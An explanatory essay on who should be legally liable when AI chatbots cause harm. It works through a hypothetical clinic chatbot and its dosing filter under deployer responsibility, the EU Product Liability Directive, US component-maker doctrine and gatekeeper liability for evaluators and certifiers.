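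The ruling supports deployer responsibility because Moffatt needed to sue only the airline and didn't have to find out who built the chatbot. But the tribunal didn't decide what happens when a supplier is at fault. Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot, and no supplier took part in the case. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, rather than holding it strictly liable. It heard nothing about how the airline had tested the chatbot and relied largely on the inconsistency between the chatbot and the web page. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics, called the ruling a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

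### Why the deployer's liability can make the vendor careful

Even if the vendor is never liable, it may still have a reason to build a good filter, because the deployer can bargain for one. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, two companies will agree on whichever precautions save them the most money, and the law determines only which of them pays.

Suppose that, without further precautions, there is a 2% chance each year that the filter's mistakes will cost the clinic's patients €10 million. The vendor could test the filter more thoroughly for €30,000, or the clinic could pay a pharmacist €40,000 to check messages that mention a dose. Each precaution halves the risk.

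| Precautions | Annual cost | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 2% | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Vendor's testing | €30,000 | 1% | €100,000 | €130,000 |
| Clinic's pharmacist | €40,000 | 1% | €100,000 | €140,000 |
| Both | €70,000 | 0.5% | €50,000 | €120,000 |

If the clinic is liable for everything, it will hire the pharmacist, because €40,000 spent on checking saves more than that in expected losses. It will also want the vendor to do the testing, which would save the clinic a further €50,000 a year. The vendor can do the testing for €30,000, so both gain if the annual fee rises by, say, €40,000, to €160,000.

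The clinic then has to make sure the testing happens. It can write the tests into the contract and ask for the results, or get the vendor to indemnify it against losses the filter causes. Under a full indemnity, the vendor would test without being told to, because testing would cut its expected loss by €50,000. It would also charge a higher fee for taking on the risk. The contract would still have to require the pharmacist's checks, because the clinic would no longer save anything by paying for them.

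If the law made the vendor liable instead, the vendor would still do the testing and could offer the clinic a discount for employing the pharmacist, so patients would be equally safe. On this argument, the law may as well make the clinic liable, because patients can find and sue it most easily.

The result depends on several conditions:

- **Patients claim and win.** If only half of the losses lead to successful claims, the testing saves the clinic €25,000 a year, which is less than it costs.
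- **The clinic can pay.** An uninsured clinic with assets of €4 million can't lose more than that, so testing is worth only €20,000 a year to it.
- **The vendor can honour its promise.** If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fee of €120,000, testing reduces the vendor's expected loss by only €600. The argument therefore depends heavily on what AI contracts usually contain.
- **The clinic can judge quality.** If it can't tell a well-tested filter from a poor one, and has no indemnity to rely on, it won't pay extra for testing. Careful vendors will then lose business to cheaper ones.
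- **Bargaining is practical.** A large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for a small clinic. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023, which NTIA quotes, proposed a law to stop software makers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract.
- **The companies can find the cause afterwards.** An indemnity for the filter's failures is worth little if the vendor can plausibly blame the clinic's settings.

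If these conditions fail, a solvent clinic may still compensate the patients, but the vendor may have little financial reason to improve the filter.

### The objection that deployers are blamed for what they cannot control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave a version of this objection its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In a February 2026 analysis of contracts for AI agents, the law firm Clifford Chance raised a similar concern about companies that use these agents.

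Elish was writing about individual workers, and the argument doesn't fully apply to organisations. A nurse can't refuse the hospital's software, but the hospital chose to buy it. Making the hospital liable may protect the nurse, as long as the hospital doesn't pass the blame to its staff.

Reed and colleagues apply the objection directly to organisations, arguing that putting the whole regulatory burden on one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Suppliers may keep what they know about a risk confidential. Even so, in their paper, which came out of a Microsoft-funded project, they would keep the organisation using the AI as the "primary responsible actor" and add duties for suppliers according to their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is compatible with letting the patients sue the clinic, provided that other companies also face consequences.

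Supporters of deployer responsibility mainly reply that a firm can decline to buy what it cannot check. The clinic did not need to offer a chatbot. If no vendor would show it test results or take responsibility for the filter, it could have kept its pharmacists answering questions. Deployers that refuse opaque products also give vendors a commercial reason to be more open. The US Federal Trade Commission reasoned similarly when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that the chain had bought from outside vendors.

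The reply is less convincing when the buyer has little choice. Core service providers run the basic account systems of many banks, and a small bank can't easily do without such a system. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports regulators' view that these firms sometimes tell banks little and can disrupt banks' efforts to check them. Many hospitals are in a similar position because they get predictive tools from the company that supplies their electronic records. Checking also becomes harder further up the chain, since a deployer usually has no contract with its suppliers' own suppliers.

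Some faults will escape everyone's checks, including the vendor's. Supporters of deployer responsibility can't blame the clinic for missing these, but they can argue that it should still be responsible because it chose to run the chatbot, earned money from it and could have insured against its failures, none of which is true of the patients.

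## The case for making model and tool suppliers liable as manufacturers

If the clinic pays for a fault that none of its own checks could have found, the vendor that built the faulty filter may owe only what its contract requires. For physical goods, product law deals with this problem by letting injured people sue the makers directly. Someone hurt when a car's brakes fail can claim from the carmaker, the brake maker or both, often without proving that either was careless, and the companies then settle between themselves who pays. Supporters of supplier liability want the same rule for AI models and safety tools.

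### Why product law lets people sue the whole chain

A driver whose brakes fail usually can't tell whether the brake pad, the software that controls it or the assembly was at fault. The makers have the designs, test results and supply contracts, so the law leaves them to argue over who was responsible. If each maker is liable for the full damages, the driver is also protected when one of them goes bankrupt.

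A driver injured by a defective car does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, because some products fail even when everyone has been careful, and a company can spread the cost of those failures over everything it sells. The same reasoning applies to an AI safety filter that misses dangerous advice.

Supplier liability may also prevent more harm than bargaining does. In the earlier example, the clinic paid its vendor for extra testing because the testing reduced the clinic's expected losses. But suppose the vendor sells the same filter to 50 clinics, and a better version would cost €1 million a year to maintain and save each clinic €50,000 a year in expected claims. No single clinic would pay €1 million to save €50,000, although the total savings would be €2.5 million. The vendor could cover the cost by charging each clinic €20,000 more a year, but only if the clinics could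 tell that the new version was better. If the vendor owed compensation to the patients of all 50 clinics, it would have a reason to build the better filter even if the clinics could not tell the difference.

### Whom the EU directive makes liable

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies these ideas to software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A chatbot that the clinic launched in 2025 would fall under the old rules unless a later update changed it so substantially that it counted as a new product.

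A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, including for their own use, or who has a product made or puts their own name on it. A component is any item, tangible or intangible, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. If a defective component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from both the component's maker and the maker of the whole product.

When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable as well. A distributor is liable only if none of these companies can be identified in the EU and the distributor fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

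Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of business. If the clinic had built a free filter into its chatbot, the patients could claim from the clinic for the filter's defects but not from the volunteers who wrote it.

#### Is a filter sold as an online service a component?

Safety-tool vendors often sell access to software that runs on their own servers, so a vendor might argue that it supplies a service, not a product. The explanatory recitals to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) largely rule that out. They treat software as a product however the customer gets it, explicitly including cloud access and software-as-a-service. Once the clinic connects the filter to its chatbot, the filter is very probably a component.

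The filter could also count as a component if it is a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. The vendor could reply that the chatbot would still answer questions without the filter. The patients would say that giving screened answers was one of the chatbot's functions. They probably don't need to win that argument, because the filter is software in any case.

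Other safety work is harder to bring under the directive, which doesn't apply to services as such. A firm whose staff read a sample of the chatbot's conversations each day would probably be outside it. Information isn't a product either, so a vendor that sold the clinic a plain list of dangerous drug names would have a good argument that it had supplied only information. The clinic would still be liable if a wrong list made its chatbot unsafe.

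The clinic might try the same argument about the chatbot's answers. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The patients would answer that the clinic's software produces the advice itself, whereas a newspaper only carries it, and that the recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The patients' reading seems better, but courts have not yet tested it. The horseradish case helps the filter's vendor less, since a filter gives no advice.

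### Which harms the directive covers

Only people can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

Compensation covers financial losses from that damage, such as lost wages after an injury. It covers pain and suffering only as far as national law allows.

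Financial loss on its own is outside the directive, and so are discrimination and breaches of privacy. A job applicant rejected by biased software has no claim under it, even if the employer bought a bias-correction tool that didn't work, and neither does a bank customer who lost savings because a fraud detector failed. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada would also have failed under it, because the chatbot's mistake cost him only money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand to act on a customer's behalf will be liable without fault for injuries, but not for financial loss alone.

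These exclusions matter because much of the safety work that companies buy, such as bias audits and fraud monitoring, is meant to prevent the excluded harms. People who suffer those harms have to rely on other law, such as the discrimination law that a job applicant in the United States used to sue the hiring-software company Workday.

### How the patients would prove their claim

The patients must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a dosing filter is a similar product.

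This is only one factor, so a single missed message wouldn't automatically make the filter defective. The vendor could point to the proof that no program can enforce certain policies perfectly, and argue that nobody is entitled to expect a filter to do so. Stating in its terms that the filter sometimes misses things would not be enough to escape liability, because the recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

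If the patients present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the filter's test results, the clinic's settings and the chatbot's logs. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
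- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patients need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

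The directive doesn't define "likely", but it must mean less than the high degree of probability that national courts often require. If an expert put the chance that the filter was defective at 60%, the patients might lose under the ordinary standard and win under the directive's.

The delay to the EU AI Act weakens one of these presumptions, because patients can't rely on a breach of the Act's high-risk rules until those rules apply. If the chatbot is a medical device, patients may still be able to rely on the EU's existing medical device rules.

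#### Defences for the component maker

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from instructions given by the product's manufacturer. The vendor would use this defence if the clinic had specified which messages the filter should let through. A loose setting that the clinic chose might count as part of the chatbot's design.

A manufacturer can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will largely keep it.

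For most products, the maker is not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but a software maker that still controls the software doesn't have this protection. If the vendor updates the filter every week and one update makes it worse, the vendor is liable for the result. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the filter safe.

### Who ends up bearing the cost

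When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them. The patients could collect the full €10 million from either the clinic or the vendor. Neither a contract between the companies nor a limit in national law can reduce what either owes the patients. The company that pays can then seek reimbursement from the other, but national law governs such claims, and the directive leaves most contract terms between companies alone.

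The result can therefore depend on which company the patients sue. Suppose a court would hold the vendor 70% responsible and the clinic 30%, and the contract caps the vendor's liability to the clinic at €120,000.

| Whom the patients sue | That company pays | It recovers from the other | Clinic's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | €10 million | €120,000, because of the cap | €9.88 million | €120,000 |
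| The vendor | €10 million | €3 million | €3 million | €7 million |

The second row assumes that the vendor can pay and that the clinic hasn't agreed to indemnify it. A small vendor may well be unable to pay €7 million, or may have insisted on an indemnity. Patients will also tend to sue the clinic because it is the party they know, even though the directive gives them a way around the cap.

The directive also lets small software companies avoid sharing the cost. A company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek any money back from that firm, which must have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The recitals justify this as support for innovation. If the clinic agreed to such a term with a small filter vendor, it could not recover even the €120,000, although the patients could still sue the vendor.

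### The directive applied to the clinic

Assume that the clinic launches its chatbot in 2027 in a member state that has put the directive into national law.

| Party | Position under the directive | Its best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, as application builder and deployer | Manufacturer of the chatbot | The harm came from information, which isn't a product |
| Model provider | Probably a component manufacturer | The clinic's design left out review by a clinician |
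| Filter vendor | Component manufacturer | The filter was as safe as anyone could expect, or the clinic's settings caused the failure |
| Evaluator | Not liable | None needed |

The clinic is the easiest to hold liable because it developed the chatbot. A manufacturer is responsible for defective components it chose to build in, so the clinic can't defend itself by blaming the filter.

The model provider is in a stronger position. The patients would have to show that the model itself was defective. A general model that sometimes gets a dose wrong may not be defective if the provider made clear that a qualified person must review individual medical advice. A warning can't excuse a defective product, but how the provider presents the model affects how safe the public can expect it to be. The provider would also argue that any defect in the chatbot came from the clinic's decision to send answers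 to patients without a clinician's review.

Such arguments are harder for the filter vendor to make, because it sold a tool for blocking unsafe dosing advice and the tool let some through. Its best defense is to prove that the clinic configured the filter incorrectly.

An evaluator that tests the chatbot and writes a report isn't on the directive's list of liable parties, which consists of manufacturers of products and components, importers, authorised representatives, and in some cases distributors, online platforms and firms that store and ship goods. A company that puts its name on a product is treated as the manufacturer only if it presents itself as one, and a "certified by" badge on the chatbot's home page suggests only that the evaluator tested it. If the evaluator also sold the clinic a monitoring program, it would be a component manufacturer for that program. Otherwise the patients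 would need another ground, usually negligence, which people harmed by certified products have used against certifiers with mixed results.

If the clinic had instead bought a finished chatbot and used it under the supplier's name, it would not be a manufacturer, and the patients would have to show that it had been negligent or had broken a contract with them. This is where the argument differs most from the deployer-responsibility view. But many deployers will still count as manufacturers, because they put their own brand on the chatbots they buy.

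### How far EU countries have got

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken only first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith. The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the new rules would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria will be late, as its government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

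A directive doesn't by itself place duties on private companies. If a country misses the deadline, patients there will have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Rules may also differ among the countries that have acted. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

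#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who sue in negligence. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced an AI system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The directive would have covered any harm for which national law allows negligence claims, potentially including discrimination and financial loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

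The withdrawal matters most to people whose harms the Product Liability Directive does not cover. A rejected job applicant, for example, must now prove a case against the software's maker under ordinary national rules, without the help that directive gives an injured patient.

In an October 2026 European Parliament debate, Socialists and Greens called for the withdrawn law to be brought back, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act can't replace that law, because it gives injured people no right to compensation. Brando Benifei, a Socialist MEP, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal in an interview (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

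### The American rules on component makers

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in an article from around 2023 that states allow different claims and that courts hadn't settled when software counts as a product. It added that a vendor is less likely to be liable if its client substantially modified the software or if the defect came from the client's specifications.

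For parts, many courts follow the component parts doctrine. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set it out in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The restatement isn't binding, but state courts often adopt its rules. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable in either of two situations:

- The component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm.
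- The seller takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A seller that does neither isn't liable, even if the finished product is dangerous. According to the restatement's commentary, a supplier shouldn't have to scrutinise a product it had no role in developing, and building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it doesn't alone count as substantial participation.

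In the clinic's case, the filter vendor would be liable in the first situation if the filter was defective. A model provider whose model was sound would be liable only in the second, and answering the clinic's technical questions wouldn't be enough. The provider would come much closer to liability if its engineers helped write the chatbot's instructions and decide how it handled medical questions.

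#### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In 2025 a federal court in Florida considered whether this doctrine could apply to Google for its alleged role in a chatbot service. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, a heavy user. She also sued Google, where Character Technologies' founders had once worked on language models, alleging that it had contributed staff, technology and computing resources to the service.

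In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims against Google, which had argued that it hadn't made or sold the app. She held that Garcia had alleged enough for Google to be liable as a component maker, on the theory that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies to proceed. Conway was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations.

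The ruling shows that section 5 can apply to a supplier upstream of the company that runs a chatbot, but it is a limited precedent. At that stage a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so nobody had proved what Google did, and Garcia alleged far closer involvement than an ordinary sale of access to a model. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. They didn't disclose the terms, and neither a jury nor an appeal court decided whether Google was liable.

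#### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would replace some of this uncertainty with a federal rule. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a system. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, which the EU directive leaves out. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability.

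The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The objection that suppliers cannot foresee every use

A company that sells a general component has little idea where it will end up. In the 1980s DuPont sold Teflon to a small company that used it in jaw implants. The implants broke down in patients' bodies, their maker went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont. Courts mostly sided with DuPont, reasoning that Teflon was a sound material with many safe uses and that DuPont hadn't designed the implant. But the cost of defending such cases led several suppliers to stop selling materials to implant makers. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects most of these suppliers from liability.

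Model providers can argue that they are in DuPont's position. The same model may write children's stories, draft contracts and answer questions about medicine, and the provider can't test it for every use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rules aimed at a general model will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the risks depend on the application. They recommend regulating particular uses and the whole chain of companies behind them.

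The analogy with Teflon isn't perfect. A model provider often knows more about its customers than DuPont did, since it can monitor how they use the service. It can also forbid certain uses and cut customers off. Providers know that people ask chatbots for medical advice, so that use is foreseeable. Even so, the objection is a good reason to hold the provider liable for defects in the model and not for every product built with it, which is roughly the line that section 5 draws.

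The objection is much weaker for safety tools. The vendor of a dosing filter chose which danger the filter should prevent and advertised it for that purpose. It can test whether the filter catches unsafe doses without foreseeing every product that might contain it. Wang and colleagues explain that such testing is easier for systems with one task because the evaluator knows what counts as success, can limit the test to the kinds of input the system will receive, and can expect others to get the same result when they repeat it.

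Some safety tools are less specific. A customer who never set Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails to block dosing advice would have a weak claim that it was defective. But a vendor that sold clinics a "medical safety filter" probably couldn't escape liability by stating in the small print that the filter wasn't suitable for dosing advice, because an EU court would look at the whole presentation of the product and its reasonably foreseeable use.

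## The case for making evaluators and certifiers liable as gatekeepers

The EU's product liability rules let the clinic's patients sue the clinic, the model provider and the filter vendor, but not the evaluator that certified the chatbot. Supporters of gatekeeper liability would let the patients sue the evaluator too, because it examined the whole system before patients used it. If the evaluator had refused the certificate, the clinic might have fixed the filter or never launched the chatbot.

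### When a private party can stop someone else's misconduct

The theory comes from the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, whose paper *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor are its main beneficiaries, but could prevent it. A gatekeeper can prevent it by refusing to cooperate. For example, if a company needs signed accounts to sell shares, its auditor can stop the sale by refusing to sign them, without having to report anyone.

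Liability makes gatekeepers check more, charge more and sometimes turn away innocent clients. Kraakman therefore thought it worthwhile only under four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
- Gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to refuse.
- A refusal reliably stops the misconduct, so the wrongdoer can't go ahead regardless or find a more obliging gatekeeper.
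- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman was thinking mainly of deliberate wrongdoing such as fraud. AI evaluators more often look for faults that their clients don't know about, but the conditions are still a useful test.

The clinic could meet the first condition by being too poor to pay damages. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion in an economic model of online platforms. If the firms that cause harm are fully liable and can pay, the platform doesn't need to be liable too. If they can't pay, making the platform liable for the remaining harm gives it more reason to check them. Under the same rule, if the clinic had €4 million in assets and its patients lost €10 million, the evaluator would be liable for the other €6 million.

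It is harder to show that gatekeeper liability is the best remedy. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that it is justified only if adding it to the liability of companies and individuals deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. A lawmaker could, for example, require the clinic to carry insurance instead.

The third condition is the hardest for AI evaluators to meet, because few of their clients need a certificate. Langenbucher notes in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) that mandatory outside checks are still rare in both EU and American AI law. If one evaluator refused to certify the clinic's chatbot, the clinic could usually hire another or launch without a certificate. Langenbucher expects investors, customers and insurers to start demanding certificates even where the law doesn't require them. A refusal would then matter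 more, although the clinic could still go to another evaluator.

A gatekeeper's responsibility also depends on when it checks. Kraakman compared some gatekeepers to bouncers, who check people once at the door, and others to chaperones, who stay and watch. An evaluator that tests a chatbot before launch is like a bouncer, and can't be blamed for a faulty filter update the following month unless the clinic also pays it to keep testing.

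### Why reputation may not be enough

The usual argument against gatekeeper liability is that gatekeepers already have good reason to be honest. An auditor with a thousand clients would be foolish to ruin its reputation for one of them. The legal scholar Stephen Choi argued in *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* that in many situations contracts alone should give certifiers enough incentive to check properly, though markets can fail.

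Partnoy replied in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) that a reputation is an asset, and a rational firm will use it up if that is more profitable than preserving it. Partnoy's example was the large accounting firms, which sold corporate tax shelters for fees based on the tax saved. Some clients offered lawyers up to $1 million for an opinion that a shelter was legitimate. Partnoy thought the accountants could sell shelters without the loss of reputation that the theory predicts, so they might take similar risks in their audits. The inference about audits is speculative, since an audit opinion is public and a tax opinion usually isn't.

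Reputation also works only if people find out about failures. A patient who took a wrong dose would probably never learn who had tested the chatbot. Even an expert may be unable to tell whether a certificate of "fairness" was wrong because, as Langenbucher points out, the word has no settled technical meaning. Young AI testing firms have little reputation to lose and may win business by being lenient. The big accounting firms have more to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they assess.

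The client could sue a careless evaluator for breach of contract, but it often has reasons not to. Eckstein and Shapira found that the outside firms that check companies' legal compliance are rarely held accountable. One obstacle in American law is the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, which stops a wrongdoer from recovering its losses from someone who took part in the same wrong. A company whose managers hid a fault may therefore be unable to sue the evaluator that overlooked it. Injured people don't face this obstacle and have no business relationship to protect, so supporters of gatekeeper liability want them to be able to sue the evaluator.

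### What a careful test is worth

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one product in ten has a serious fault, that each fault an evaluator misses costs the public €10 million, and that the client fixes every fault the evaluator finds.

| | Careless test | Careful test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | €10,000 | €60,000 |
| Share of faults found | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that a product has a missed fault | 7% | 1% |
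| Expected harm per product | €700,000 | €100,000 |

Careful testing costs €50,000 more than careless testing and prevents €600,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But an evaluator that never pays for missed faults can charge for a careful test, do a careless one and keep the €50,000 if clients can't tell the difference.

If the evaluator must pay for every fault it misses, up to a cap, a careless evaluator expects to pay 7% of the cap per product and a careful one 1%. Careful testing costs an extra €50,000, so it saves the evaluator money only if 6% of the cap is more than that, which requires a cap above about €833,000. With a cap of €500,000, careful testing would reduce the expected payment by only €30,000, and the evaluator would do better to be careless.

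#### Two ways to limit the bill

In 2001, Partnoy proposed strict liability for financial gatekeepers, which would make them liable even if they had investigated properly. A gatekeeper could limit its share to a percentage of what its client owed investors, as long as it disclosed the percentage and stayed above a legal minimum of perhaps 1% to 5%. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, proposed instead to cap the gatekeeper's liability at a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client, for example ten times. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes and criticises Coffee's proposal.

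In the example, neither limit would be high enough to make careful testing worth its cost to the evaluator. A cap of ten times the €60,000 fee is €600,000. If the evaluator raised its fee to cover its expected payments, the cap would rise to about €667,000, which is still too low. The multiple would have to be about 13. A 5% share of the €10 million would be €500,000, and the evaluator would have to bear more than about 8.3%.

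A 5% share of the harm grows as the harm does, while Coffee's revenue cap stays the same. If a missed fault cost €20 million, the share would be €1 million, enough to make care worthwhile. Partnoy objected mainly that the revenue cap would lead gatekeepers to take too little care over large frauds and too much over small ones. He added that a gatekeeper couldn't easily charge a suspicious client more, because a higher fee would also raise the cap.

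Coffee worried that under a percentage limit, a huge loss could bankrupt the gatekeeper. Partnoy answered that settlements in American securities cases averaged only about $15 million to $25 million from 2000 to 2002. A limit of ten times the average audit fee of $1.3 million would be $13 million, so the two limits would cost auditors similar amounts on average.

The risk of bankruptcy is more serious for a small AI testing firm, which may not have €833,000. The firm would need insurance, but a policy that covered every missed fault for a fixed premium would remove its reason to be careful. To prevent this, the insurer would have to inspect the firm's work or make the firm bear part of each loss.

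#### Why sound clients might leave

Without a cap on liability, the evaluator has a strong reason to be careful, since careless testing would cost it another €600,000 per product. But even careful testing misses one fault in ten, so the evaluator has to charge each client €160,000, which covers €60,000 for the test and €100,000 for liability.

This €100,000 is not a new cost to society, because without evaluator liability, injured people or the clients that compensate them bear it. But adding it to the price of a test changes who buys one. Hamdani (2003) warned in *Gatekeeper Liability* that higher prices may drive away only the law-abiding clients, because the others have more to gain from the gatekeeper's approval. Similarly, higher test prices can drive away only the clients with sound products if clients know more about their products than the evaluator does.

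If an evaluator has 100 clients, 90 of them with sound products, and half of the 90 decide that a certificate isn't worth €160,000, 55 clients remain. The evaluator still expects to miss one fault, so it must charge each client about €242,000, and more clients with sound products will leave. If they all left, the remaining ten would have to pay €1.06 million each. Few would, and the market for certificates would collapse.

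If the law made testing compulsory, clients with sound products could not leave the market for it. Hamdani also weighed the harm of their leaving against the benefit that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. And when clients don't know whether their products are faulty, as is common with AI, those with sound products have no special reason to leave.

#### Liability only for carelessness

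The law could instead make the evaluator pay only if it was negligent. A careful evaluator would then owe nothing for the faults it missed and could keep charging €60,000, so sound clients would stay. A careless one would expect to pay €700,000 per product if everyone it harmed could prove carelessness. Even if claims succeeded for only one in ten of the faults it missed, it would expect to pay €70,000, which is more than it saved by being careless. Carelessness would save it money only if fewer than about one in 14 of those faults led to full compensation. This assumes that the evaluator can pay and that courts never mistake careful work for careless work.

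Partnoy preferred strict liability because arguing over fault is expensive. Firms that can escape liability by proving they were diligent also spend money building that defence instead of looking for fraud. Langenbucher thinks strict liability fits AI evaluators badly. Their clients often hire them to answer one question, such as whether a hiring tool is biased, and give them limited access to the system, so they may not be the cheapest cost avoiders. The standards are also so vague that insurers would struggle to price the risk, and evaluators afraid of being sued might recommend excessive precautions.

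These objections are weaker against negligence liability than against strict liability. An evaluator hired only to look for bias would not be careless if it missed a dosing error. Vague standards remain a problem, because a court needs some idea of what a competent test looks like. Langenbucher would rely on licensing, independence and disclosure instead of strict liability.

Lawmakers have been reluctant to expand liability even for auditors. After the accounting scandal at the payments company Wirecard, Germany raised the caps on auditors' liability to the companies they audit and removed the caps for gross negligence, but gave investors no new claim. Langenbucher reports that after the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States changed how it supervised auditors but did not fundamentally change their liability. For now, anyone harmed by a careless certificate depends mostly on how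 courts interpret the general law of negligence.

### When a stranger can sue a careless certifier

In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and gave the company 32 signed copies to show to lenders and others. The accounts put the company's net worth at about $1 million, but it was insolvent. A lender called Ultramares relied on the certificate and lost money when Stern went bankrupt. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence, though the lender could still try to prove fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

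Partnoy notes that some other American courts have held accountants liable to third parties whose reliance the accountants could have foreseen. But a rejected job applicant typically suffers no physical harm, and would face much the same objection as Ultramares did if they sued the auditor of an employer's software for negligence.

American law gives people who suffer physical harm a better chance. Section 324A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) covers anyone who performs a service for someone else and should recognise that it is necessary to protect a third person. If they do it carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they can be liable, provided that one of the following is true:

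- Their carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- They had taken over a duty that their client owed to the injured person.
- The client or the injured person relied on the service.

The rule on reliance would help the clinic's patients most, because they had never seen the certificate but could show that the clinic relied on it when it decided to launch.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters' Laboratories, the testing organisation that had approved its design. A federal court in Delaware applied section 324A and refused to dismiss the claim before trial. The court held that a tester could be liable but did not decide whether Underwriters' Laboratories had been careless.

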